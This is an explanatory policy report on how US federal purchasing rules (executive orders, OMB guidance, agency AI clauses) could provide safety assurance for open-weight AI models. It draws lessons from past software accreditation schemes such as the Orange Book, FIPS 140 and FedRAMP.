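# Government purchasing rules as a lever for safety assurance of open-weight AI models

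## How does a government purchase put conditions on software?

Government procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies. US federal contracts total more than $760 billion a year, and awards for AI came to $3.3 billion in 2022, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). Suppliers that want this money have to accept the buyer's terms. Governments have long used those terms to influence matters beyond the purchase itself, such as wages on building sites or the security of computer networks.

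Agencies now also buy large language models, AI systems that generate text in response to a user's prompt. Such a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, usually without paying or contacting the developer. These open-weight models fit poorly with purchasing rules, which assume a seller. Officials who want safety assurance, meaning evidence that a model behaves acceptably for its use, have to work out which of their usual tools still apply when there is no seller.

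### From a policy aim to a supplier's duty

Suppose an invented agency, the Federal Ferry Office, wants a language model to summarise accident reports. Its contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, receives many of the contract's terms through a chain that starts with Congress or the president.

In 2002, Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act, which required agencies to secure their information systems, including those that contractors ran for them, and required the standards institute NIST to write the standards. Officials then made NIST's security controls a mandatory term for suppliers, as Schoemaker recounts.

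A more recent chain of public documents began in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He told agency heads to buy only language models that meet two principles: "truth-seeking", which concerns factual accuracy, and "ideological neutrality", which concerns political slant. These principles cover only a small part of what safety researchers worry about, but the same process could be used for any other aim. The order placed duties on officials, not companies. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding memoranda to agencies, 120 days to write guidance.

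The Office of Management and Budget issued that guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB turned the two principles into a list of documents that agencies must request from vendors, and told agencies to mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The document that reaches suppliers most directly is the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 letter to the department's contracting officers with a ready-made clause attached. A contractor that signs this clause must document the model's known failure modes, test it for bias, give advance written notice of material changes and re-verify compliance every year. More than nine months passed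 between the president's signature and the first day a company could have obligations to the Energy Department under the clause.

The requirements also changed as they passed from the president to the agencies. The president wanted vendors to pay the cost of decommissioning a model if an agency terminated the contract for non-compliance. The Energy Department's clause has no such term. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, capped that liability at 25% of the affected order in its own AI clause. OMB exempted national security systems, and the Energy Department then excluded, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

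Other clauses come through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Formally changing the FAR takes a rulemaking with public comment, so agencies often begin with a "deviation", an authorised departure from the existing text that they can use at once. GSA (2026) allows deviations from its own purchasing regulation to add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires. But when agencies buy commercial products, the FAR generally steers them toward customary commercial terms, according to a Lawfare article on GSA's draft AI clause, so someone has to justify each special condition as an exception.

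The government has a contract with the main contractor but not with the subcontractors below it. A flow-down term partly closes this gap by requiring the main contractor to put the same condition into its subcontracts. The Energy Department's clause flows down to all subcontractors at every tier. GSA's AI clause is narrower and covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Neither clause binds a developer who has put weights on a public website if nobody in the contracting chain has hired them, because that developer is not a subcontractor.

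A bidder that refuses the terms does not get the award. If a contractor breaks the terms after signing, the Energy Department's clause requires the government to first send a written notice and set a period in which the contractor must fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor fails, the department may withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the past-performance evaluations that count in later competitions, or terminate the contract. Some clauses allow heavier penalties. In a 2026 deviation that implements a different executive order, on discrimination by contractors, GSA (2026) states that a breach may lead to suspension or debarment, which temporarily bars a company from all federal contracting.

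A supplier that knowingly uses a false statement to get paid also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, in which the government can recover three times its loss plus penalties. The statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. OMB's stated reason for the "material" label was to support termination for default, but the label also helps the government in such a suit. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a label like this is relevant but not decisive.

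### Why a purchasing condition is not a regulation

Unlike a regulation, which applies to everyone who does the regulated thing, a purchasing condition applies only to companies that choose to sell to the government. A company that dislikes the condition can refuse it and keep selling to everyone else. President Trump relied on this difference in the order, which says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market but accepts a duty over what it buys. The limited reach appeals to an administration that does not want to legislate for the whole industry.

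The main objection to setting conditions through purchasing is that a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Tillipman (2026) made this point in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, and also argued that agreements between the government and single vendors lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Her subject was the military use of AI, where the dispute was over how far a vendor may restrict the government, but the point about signatories holds for any contract. OMB's memorandum illustrates the lack of durability, since it lapses two years after its date of issue unless the OMB director decides otherwise. Purchasing conditions can still spread beyond those who sign, since companies often extend to their commercial customers the practices they adopted for federal ones. Companies do this because they find one way of working cheaper than two, and the contract gives private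 customers no right to those practices.

### Four ways to check a condition

The cheapest check is an attestation, the supplier's own signed statement. The Department of Defense relied on attestations in its first cybersecurity rules for contractors. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Schoemaker takes this as proof that self-certification was not enough. Nine firms are a small sample, but an honest self-check should have caught the basic failures.

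An outside laboratory or auditor costs more than self-assessment. In the draft of a later defence rule, officials estimated that self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for assessment and certification. Neither figure included the cost of the security measures themselves. Outside assessors may have skills that the government lacks, but the supplier usually pays them. Schoemaker recommends using outside auditors and leaving the final approval to the government.

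Government assessors can also do the checking. After the 2019 audit, the Defense Department based its confidence in a supplier on how thorough the check had been: low if the supplier had assessed itself, medium if department staff had read the security plans and interviewed the supplier, and high if they had gone on site to see whether the plans were in force. The number of qualified officials limits how many of these government checks can be done.

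Finally, the buyer can test the product. This is easier with a language model than with most software, since an official can learn a good deal by typing questions. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a service that lets agencies try several leading models (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*). GSA also reserved a right in its AI clause to run automated assessments of a contractor's model. But agencies also need people who know how to test. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) found from interviews with officials and outside experts that agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate AI vendors properly and relied on the vendors themselves, even to find bias.

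Real clauses combine these methods. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor runs and scores the bias tests, using test suites that the government defines or approves, and gives the government summary results on request. The Ferry Office could do better at little expense. Before paying, it could test the model on a few hundred old accident reports that it has withheld from the contractor and whose correct summaries its staff already know.

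### What "open" means

GSA's AI clause defines two kinds of model that people often call "open source AI", according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. A fully open model makes its architecture, parameters, code and datasets all public for inspection. The code includes programs for training, validating and running the model and for processing its data. A model published with its training code but without its data fits neither definition neatly.

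The difference matters for assurance because an outsider can, in principle, read what went into a fully open model and repeat parts of its training, but has to rely on the developer for any account of how an open-weight model was made. Outsiders can still run an open-weight model as often as they like and examine its internals. Anyone may also make a derivative of an open-weight model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), compressing it or merging it with another, and may publish the result under a new name.

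### Evaluation, documentation and provenance

Safety assurance for a model comes in three kinds, each of which answers a question that the others leave open.

Evaluation tests how the model behaves. In one method from OMB's memorandum, the prompt pair, a tester asks the same question twice with the political side reversed and compares the answers. Other evaluations measure accuracy or check whether the model's safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. Testers can try only a sample of inputs, so good results don't guarantee that the model will behave well on others.

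Documentation records what the makers did and knew. Most of the items on OMB's minimum list are documentation: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training process, the known risks and the test scores. The Ferry Office would need this documentation to interpret its own tests. If the developer trained the model on published accident reports and the Office tests it on those same reports, a high score may reflect memory and be a poor guide to the model's performance on next year's accidents, and the Office couldn't tell this from the score.

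Provenance is a checkable record of where a model came from, what its makers built it on and who has changed it since. The Office can use it to check whether a model is the one it is said to be. For a downloaded file, the simplest check is a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from the whole file. If the fingerprint of the Office's copy matches the one the developer published, the two files are identical. A match does not show how the developer trained the model, but without one the card and the test scores might describe a different file.

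OMB asked for much less on this last point. An agency that decides it needs more than the minimum may ask about training outside the United States and about changes a vendor has made to someone else's model. The vendor answers both requests with a statement, which does not give the agency a way to check that the weights in use are the ones described.

### Three routes to an open-weight model

The Ferry Office could start using the same open-weight model in three ways, and its power to demand any of this evidence depends on which one it chooses.

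The Office could buy a hosted service, in which a cloud company downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells the Office access. The Office then has a contract it can enforce against the seller, but the seller did not train the model and may know no more about the training than the developer has published. OMB acknowledged this problem, noting that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. The Energy Department's clause also allows for it, requiring the contractor to describe data characteristics "where reasonably knowable" and to report changes in training data only as far as it knows of them and can disclose them.

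A contractor could also build the model into a product, such as a case-management system for accident investigators. The Office would then buy the model as part of the system. OMB requires agencies to ask about models acquired this way too. Under the Energy Department's clause, a contractor supplying a derivative of someone else's model must, on request, report what it changed and how the changes should affect behaviour and risk. OMB's memorandum does not cover a model that a contractor chooses to use only in its own back office.

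Tillipman observes that rights and remedies depend on who holds the contract and how the model reaches the user. This applies fully to open-weight models, though her example was a closed one, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon had a direct agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and also received Claude on classified networks through a system supplied by Palantir. A separate commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic may govern use through that system, and the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic may not settle what use is allowed.

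On the remaining route, the Ferry Office's staff download the weights and run them on the Office's computers. They accept a licence but place no order and pay no one, so there is no supplier to sign a clause, attest to anything or lose a payment. OMB does not require agencies to apply its memorandum to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence. It advises them to set up procedures for their own due diligence before use, which leaves the Ferry Office to find the evidence itself.

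## Did product accreditation make commercial software more secure?

Since the 1980s, governments have had software tested before buying it. In this process, called product accreditation, testers compare the product with a published standard, and an official body approves it if it passes. The Ferry Office's laptops almost certainly contain accredited parts, such as the disk encryption component.

Governments have tied three large accreditation schemes to their purchases, and the evidence that these schemes improved products' security features is stronger than the evidence that they reduced flaws. A tester can fairly easily check that a product has a security feature, such as a login or an encryption function, and that the feature works as specified. It is much harder to show that the product contains no flaw an attacker could exploit.

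### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US military wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without a security clearance also used. A panel of experts had warned the Defense Department that no system of the time could do this safely. The department then funded research for much of the 1970s on more secure operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's files and users. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that officials changed strategy late in the decade, deciding to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial computer products against them. Lipner had worked on the early research and reviewed the criteria before they were published.

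The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover, came out in August 1983. They sorted products into seven classes, from D (minimal protection) to A1 (formally verified design). A class C2 system made each user log in, let users decide who could open their files, kept a log for auditors and ensured that a new file held no data from a deleted one. A class B1 system also put a classification label on each file and enforced it whatever the file's owner wanted.

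Government staff and researchers from federally funded centres did the evaluations for a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA). Vendors did not have to hire a laboratory, but they paid for their own preparation, which grew expensive. Evaluators asked for design documents even at the lower classes, where the criteria required little. Companies added staff or hired contractors to write them, and according to Lipner the documents satisfied the evaluators without guiding the programmers. Vendors also found the decisions hard to predict. In 1988 someone wrote, in the online forum that evaluators and vendors shared, that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". IBM had reason to expect C2 for RACF, which controlled access to files on its mainframes, because an early draft of the criteria had listed it as an example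 of that class. RACF got C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from new files.

The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to pass C2 quickly and then move up to the higher classes, which offered the real protection for classified data. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached class B2 or above. The government concentrated on C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the evaluation centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92".

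The mandate worked, though late. Evaluators completed at most six evaluations a year through 1992, but 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, some of them repeat evaluations of newer versions. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so an agency could hardly buy a commercial system that had not passed. The features in C2 are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway, and there is no comparison group to settle it.

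Products in the higher classes never found a market. Commercial customers did not want classification labels, and the Naval Research Laboratory tried a military message system built on the underlying security model and found it almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. Lipner judged that the government was too small a buyer to change how vendors built their products.

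Other pressures also weakened the Orange Book. Evaluation took vendors a lot of time and money, and each new version had to be evaluated again to be listed. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's contributors, points out that the criteria dealt with standalone computers while customers were connecting theirs to networks. And because the NSA's centre accepted only American vendors, other countries set up their own schemes, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations.

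### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999. A vendor lists the security functions it claims for a product, or takes them from a published profile, and pays a licensed commercial laboratory to evaluate the product against those claims. In the scheme's early years, evaluation often took a year or more. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which covers a named version in a particular configuration. Countries in the scheme accept each other's certificates. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

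This solved the problem of double evaluation, but evaluated products still had security flaws. Early Common Criteria evaluations, like the Orange Book's, required extensive design documentation. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial products. Lipner reports that evaluated products held up no better under attack than others, but gives no counts, so the size of any difference is unknown. From about 2005 some member countries questioned whether the process worked, and the members eventually concluded that examining products in detail brought no benefit. They moved to a narrower method, in which a standard lists specific features and the tests that show each one works. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not provide enough security benefit to justify its cost.

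These officials had reason to defend the scheme, which makes their conclusion more credible. It is also relevant to what a government could ask of AI vendors. Agencies now request a lot of documentation from them, and software evaluators could read a great deal of documentation and still miss vulnerabilities.

### FIPS 140

A narrower scheme has done better. Since 1995, NIST and its Canadian partner have validated cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data and create and store the keys. They validate the modules against FIPS 140, one of the Federal Information Processing Standards. US agencies that need encryption must use validated modules. According to the main page of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with anything else counts as unprotected.

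A vendor that wants a certificate hires an accredited laboratory to check that the module's algorithms give the right outputs, and that the module handles keys properly and tests itself at start-up. At higher levels the module must also resist physical tampering. The laboratory sends a report to NIST and the Canadian centre, whose staff review it, ask questions and issue the certificate. The laboratory pays NIST a review fee, and the vendor bears the cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a consultancy's analysis of encryption hardware, estimates that fees, testing and advice can easily exceed $200,000.

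The best evidence of benefit is the number of flaws that the laboratories found. In October 2002 the programme's director, Annabelle Lee, said that 80 of 164 submitted modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 implementations of encryption algorithms had security flaws (Route Fifty, *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*, 2002). NIST's 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reported that a higher share of submitted modules, 61%, had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during testing.

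NIST concluded that without the programme the federal government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented encryption. The counts do not fully support this conclusion, because it assumes that vendors would have sold the modules as submitted, and some may have left errors for the laboratory to find. The totals also mix serious flaws with minor ones. Still, a bad random number generator can make encryption worthless, and in these cases someone found the fault before an agency relied on the product. No other accreditation scheme has produced comparable numbers.

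The share of flawed modules did not fall between 2002 and 2011, so vendors seem to have fixed the flaws that testing found without learning to submit clean modules. Other possible reasons are that the standard changed and that the number of participating companies grew from 60 to more than 350, many of them presumably new to the process.

In FIPS testing, a laboratory can compare a module's output with a known correct answer, because a standard encryption algorithm has only one correct output for a given key and message. A language model asked to summarise a ferry accident could give a thousand acceptable answers and many subtly wrong ones. A laboratory could use the FIPS method to check a model's file format or fingerprint, but not, in general, to check whether its behaviour is safe.

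### Certified products that failed

Laboratories have passed modules with serious flaws even with a precise standard. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a critique of the programme from the engineering blog 808bits, lists several, including ROCA and Dual_EC_DRBG.

ROCA was a flaw in a code library by the chipmaker Infineon that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key is built from two very large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes their product, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. To save time, Infineon's library picked primes that fitted a pattern. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that this pattern made weak keys recognisable almost instantly from the published number. For common key lengths, they could also calculate the secret primes with computing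 power that a determined attacker could obtain. The library was in chips that held FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them.

A simple functional test would not have caught this, because the numbers were prime and the keys encrypted and decrypted correctly. The weakness was in how the library chose the primes, and finding it took researchers who were looking for an attack.

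The fault in Dual_EC_DRBG was in the standard itself. It was one of the random number generators that NIST approved in 2006, and the NSA had played a leading part in its design. The standard prescribes two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the first coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can recover sQ from one block of output by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part. They can then multiply sQ by d to get sP, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. This gives them the generator's next secret, from which they can predict everything it will produce. Anyone who chose P and Q could have chosen them so as to know d.

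Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out publicly in 2007 that the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm could contain a back door. NIST kept recommending it until 2013, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST removed the algorithm from its recommendations in 2014. Until then, a laboratory that found an implementation faithful to the standard was certifying the weakness as correct behaviour. Testing also missed an ordinary bug. In 2013 the OpenSSL project, which maintains a free encryption library, disclosed that the Dual_EC_DRBG code in its validated module failed whenever anyone tried to use it.

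Certification can introduce a flaw. 808bits describes a validated YubiKey, a small device for logging in, that was less secure than the consumer model. The self-tests that FIPS requires left predictable data in memory, which the device then used instead of random numbers.

Many flaws also lie outside the part that was tested. A FIPS 140 certificate covers a product's cryptographic module, not the rest of the product. Ryan Hurst, who has collected the public FIPS 140 records into one dataset, gives the example of U-Boot, which starts up many devices and in some certified products checks that their software is genuine. Researchers at the security company Binarly, which Hurst advises, found flaws in the code that prepares the data for that check, although the cryptography itself was sound. In *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, Hurst argues that a certificate is a starting point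 for questions to the vendor, but that most buyers look no further than the certificate.

### One version in one configuration

NIST's certificate for the encryption module of the programming language Go, number 5581, illustrates how narrow the approval is. It covers one module at the lowest of four security levels. It holds only when the module runs in its "approved mode", and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside. It expires on 12 November 2031, five years after NIST issued it.

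Buyers do not always keep products in the tested configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who bought one maker's certified key-storage devices switched the certified mode off. One salesperson's estimate is weak evidence, but buyers have little incentive to keep that mode on if a rule requires the certificate at purchase and nobody checks afterwards. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a validated module is also outside its tested configuration when it runs on an operating system the laboratory did not test.

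Security fixes cause a more serious conflict. When a vendor repairs a flaw in a validated module, the repaired version is a different module, so the old certificate does not cover it until the vendor has the certificate updated. OpenSSL (2024) reported going through this with a minor flaw. While the update is pending, the Ferry Office would have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Shorter procedures exist for security fixes, but they still take time.

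This problem would be worse for open-weight models because anyone can change downloaded weights, whereas a software vendor decides when its product changes. If a laboratory certified a published model and the Ferry Office then fine-tuned it on old accident reports, the certified model would no longer be the one in use. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the Office could not assume that the laboratory's results still held. Checking the file's fingerprint would show that it had changed, but not whether the change affected safety.

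### How long certification takes in 2026

Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, report that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, while software makers release new products in weeks or months. They blame limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation. Lawlor (2025), in a talk at an OpenSSL conference, said a typical validation at the lowest level took about a year, of which only two to four months was testing.

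The wait for review has shortened. The first version of the Go module entered NIST's queue in May 2025 and waited 200 days for review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It left the queue after about eleven months. The next version joined in April 2026, waited 80 days and left after six and a half months. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 modules on it. Only 12 were waiting for review to start, and eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had waited between 11 and 15 months. NIST does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid the fee, so NIST may not have caused these delays. Most of the other 170 modules were under review or at the stage where reviewers and the laboratory exchange comments.

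A change of standard can also end the approval of an unchanged product. NIST began accepting modules under a new edition, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020, and on 21 September 2026 it retired the certificates issued under the old one, FIPS 140-2. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. Retirement pushes vendors to meet newer requirements, but it also reduces the choice of products for a while, and vendors that have left the business will not renew their certificates.

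Slow validation also harms security. Experts expect future quantum computers to break much of today's encryption, so NIST has approved new algorithms that should resist them. OpenSSL added two of these in April 2025, but NIST certified its module only 19 months later, in November 2026. Hurst found that by December 2026, only 23 of the 854 modules on record under FIPS 140-3 covered either algorithm. Web browsers already use the new algorithms, but agencies that must buy validated products have few options that support them.

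NIST is trying to speed up the process by automating parts of it. Celi and colleagues built a system that works out which tests apply to a module and checks a laboratory's submission for gaps before a reviewer sees it. NIST is bringing these tools into regular use this year. It plans to keep people in the process, since someone still has to catch errors such as the project's own example of a laboratory submitting a network switch as software.

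## What did security authorization do for cloud services and contractors?

Governments check cloud services, such as email or a chatbot that runs on the seller's computers, through authorization. These services hold agency files and may change every week, whereas a certificate for an encryption module covers one version of one component. An official reads a security assessment and, if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, signs an authorization to operate (ATO). US agencies share much of this work through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB set up in 2011 and GSA runs.

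FedRAMP has spared agencies a lot of repeated work and led some providers to rebuild parts of their services. The evidence that it reduced break-ins is weak. For an AI service, the assessment covers the computers around the model much better than the model itself.

### How a service gets authorized

Suppose the Ferry Office wants to buy access to a hosted chatbot that no other agency uses. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps as they stood before a recent redesign.

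Authorization starts with an impact level, which depends on how much harm a leak, an alteration or an outage would cause. A service is low impact if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Accident reports include the names of injured passengers, so the Office would probably choose moderate.

The impact level determines the baseline, a list of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A control is a security requirement, such as recording who opened which file. Under the catalogue's fifth revision, the FedRAMP baseline has 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high. The provider writes a plan explaining how it meets each control.

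The provider then hires an accredited outside assessor, who tests the controls and writes a report. The provider lists the remaining weaknesses and says when it will fix them. The Office's staff read the documents and question the provider and the assessor. If the risk seems acceptable, the Office's authorizing official signs the ATO. Finally, FedRAMP's staff review the assessment and add the service to a public list, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

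If the Coast Guard wants the same chatbot, its staff can use the existing assessment, but its own official still has to sign an authorization to operate (ATO). According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people believed that a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk. To end the confusion, FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification".

After the authorization is signed, the provider keeps scanning for weaknesses and sends the results to its agency customers, who should read them. This stage is called continuous monitoring.

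FedRAMP does not apply to a private cloud that one organisation runs for itself entirely inside federal buildings. If the Ferry Office downloaded an open-weight model onto its own computers, it would need no FedRAMP certification, though one of its officials would still have to sign an ATO for the system.

### Adoption, cost and delay

By GAO's count, the 24 major agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. FedRAMP had authorized 300 services by April 2023, so each service had almost five agency authorizations on average. Most of these must have reused an assessment that someone else had already reviewed, as the programme intended.

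OMB had made FedRAMP mandatory, but in 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use it. Nine agencies reported unauthorized cloud services for the first quarter of fiscal 2023, including GSA, which runs the programme. GAO blamed this partly on OMB's inadequate monitoring of compliance. Some officials said the services they used met a special need or predated FedRAMP.

The cost figures are rough estimates, and they don't all cover the same expenses. Five agencies gave GAO estimates of what they spent to sponsor a service, that is, to be the first agency to authorize it. Nearly all fell between $69,000 and $400,000, but the full range was $12,000 to $706,000. Eight providers estimated their own costs at between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, about $12.4 million combined. One provider's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small company's $3 million also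 covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. GAO concluded that OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was meeting its goal of cutting costs.

Delay was a bigger complaint. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that at the start of fiscal 2025, final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had finished the process in 13 years. Providers also struggled to find a sponsor, because agencies that wanted a service did not want to pay for its first authorization.

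A cloud provider does not always need FedRAMP certification before it can sell to an agency. Edwards (2026), in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified this in a July 2026 memo on contract awards. This should help small companies, which would otherwise have to pay for an assessment before they had a customer.

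### FedRAMP 20x and the fast lane for AI

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that it said would cut authorization times by up to half. Providers used to describe their controls in long documents. Under 20x, their systems automatically produce security measurements, which FedRAMP judges against a list of Key Security Indicators. For example, a provider that once wrote that its administrators use two-step login would now supply data from the login system to show it. Providers also no longer need an agency sponsor.

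Decisions soon came faster, including those under the old process. FedRAMP (2025) reported in June 2025 that it was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorization. That covers only the final review, and preparation can take far longer. According to its official timeline, FedRAMP issued 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. By September 2025, it had authorized 12 of 26 submissions in the first 20x pilot, which was limited to low-impact services.

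In June 2026, FedRAMP published a rulebook that opened the new route to all providers. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old process. Existing certifications under the old process stay valid until at least the end of 2028. Four classes replace the impact levels for services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class A is an entry level for providers that plan to move up, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels.

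Under the new rules, providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by another law firm, Crowell & Moring. They no longer have to report incidents that involve only a potential loss. FedRAMP expects validated encryption only for sensitive data and no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive. Other duties have grown, and a provider that neglects its continuing obligations will lose its certification. The added freedom may well let competent providers choose better controls than a fixed list would require, but it also gives careless ones more room to choose badly, and agencies will have to distinguish between them.

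AI services got a fast lane in August 2025. FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria for moving a chatbot to the front of the queue:

- The service has business features such as single sign-on, access rights that depend on a user's role, and usage analytics.
- The provider keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from an agency's data leaves that agency's environment without permission.
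- At least five major agencies want the service, or the council of agency chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main contract programme.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that as of 3 November 2026, Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, had just received the first Class C certification under the final 20x rules. ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Nearly 100 more products, some of them Anthropic's, had started the process. Seven services held the new Class A certification.

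### Are authorized services safer?

FedRAMP led some cloud providers to add security controls. Eight of the 13 providers that GAO questioned said they had to make costly changes to their services to meet the requirements, and two of them had to change how they encrypted data. This evidence doesn't show whether fewer attackers got in, which would require comparing break-ins at authorized services with those at similar unauthorized ones.

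In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read the mail of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and others. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the officials' mail was in GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and outside experts, explained the attack in its April 2024 report. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key, which identifies the user to the mail server. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could forge tokens. Tokens signed with a consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the mail servers accept them. The old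 key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. The company could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key.

The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had failed to replace keys regularly, which is an ordinary security practice, and that failure mattered more than any unusual technique. But the key belonged to Microsoft's consumer business, so assessors of the government service might have had no reason to examine it. The State Department discovered the intrusion because its staff had set up an alert on detailed mail logs that Microsoft sold as an extra. The board recommended that FedRAMP be able to hold special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents.

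One intrusion doesn't show whether authorization works, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. ProPublica's March 2026 investigation of a second Microsoft product, GCC High, is more damaging to FedRAMP because it concerns the review process. GCC High holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The Justice Department authorized it in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for review. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, which other large providers routinely supplied. Microsoft never provided enough detail to satisfy them, even for the email component the reviewers had chosen as a starting point. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process.

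A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. His team got through only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The reviewers' main reason was that several agencies already depended on the product. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use it during the review, so by the end a refusal would have hurt the government as much as Microsoft.

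Microsoft disputes this account. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. ProPublica did not report a break-in at GCC High, so the product may be secure.

The case also shows a weakness in having vendors pay their own assessors. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and GSA denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest.

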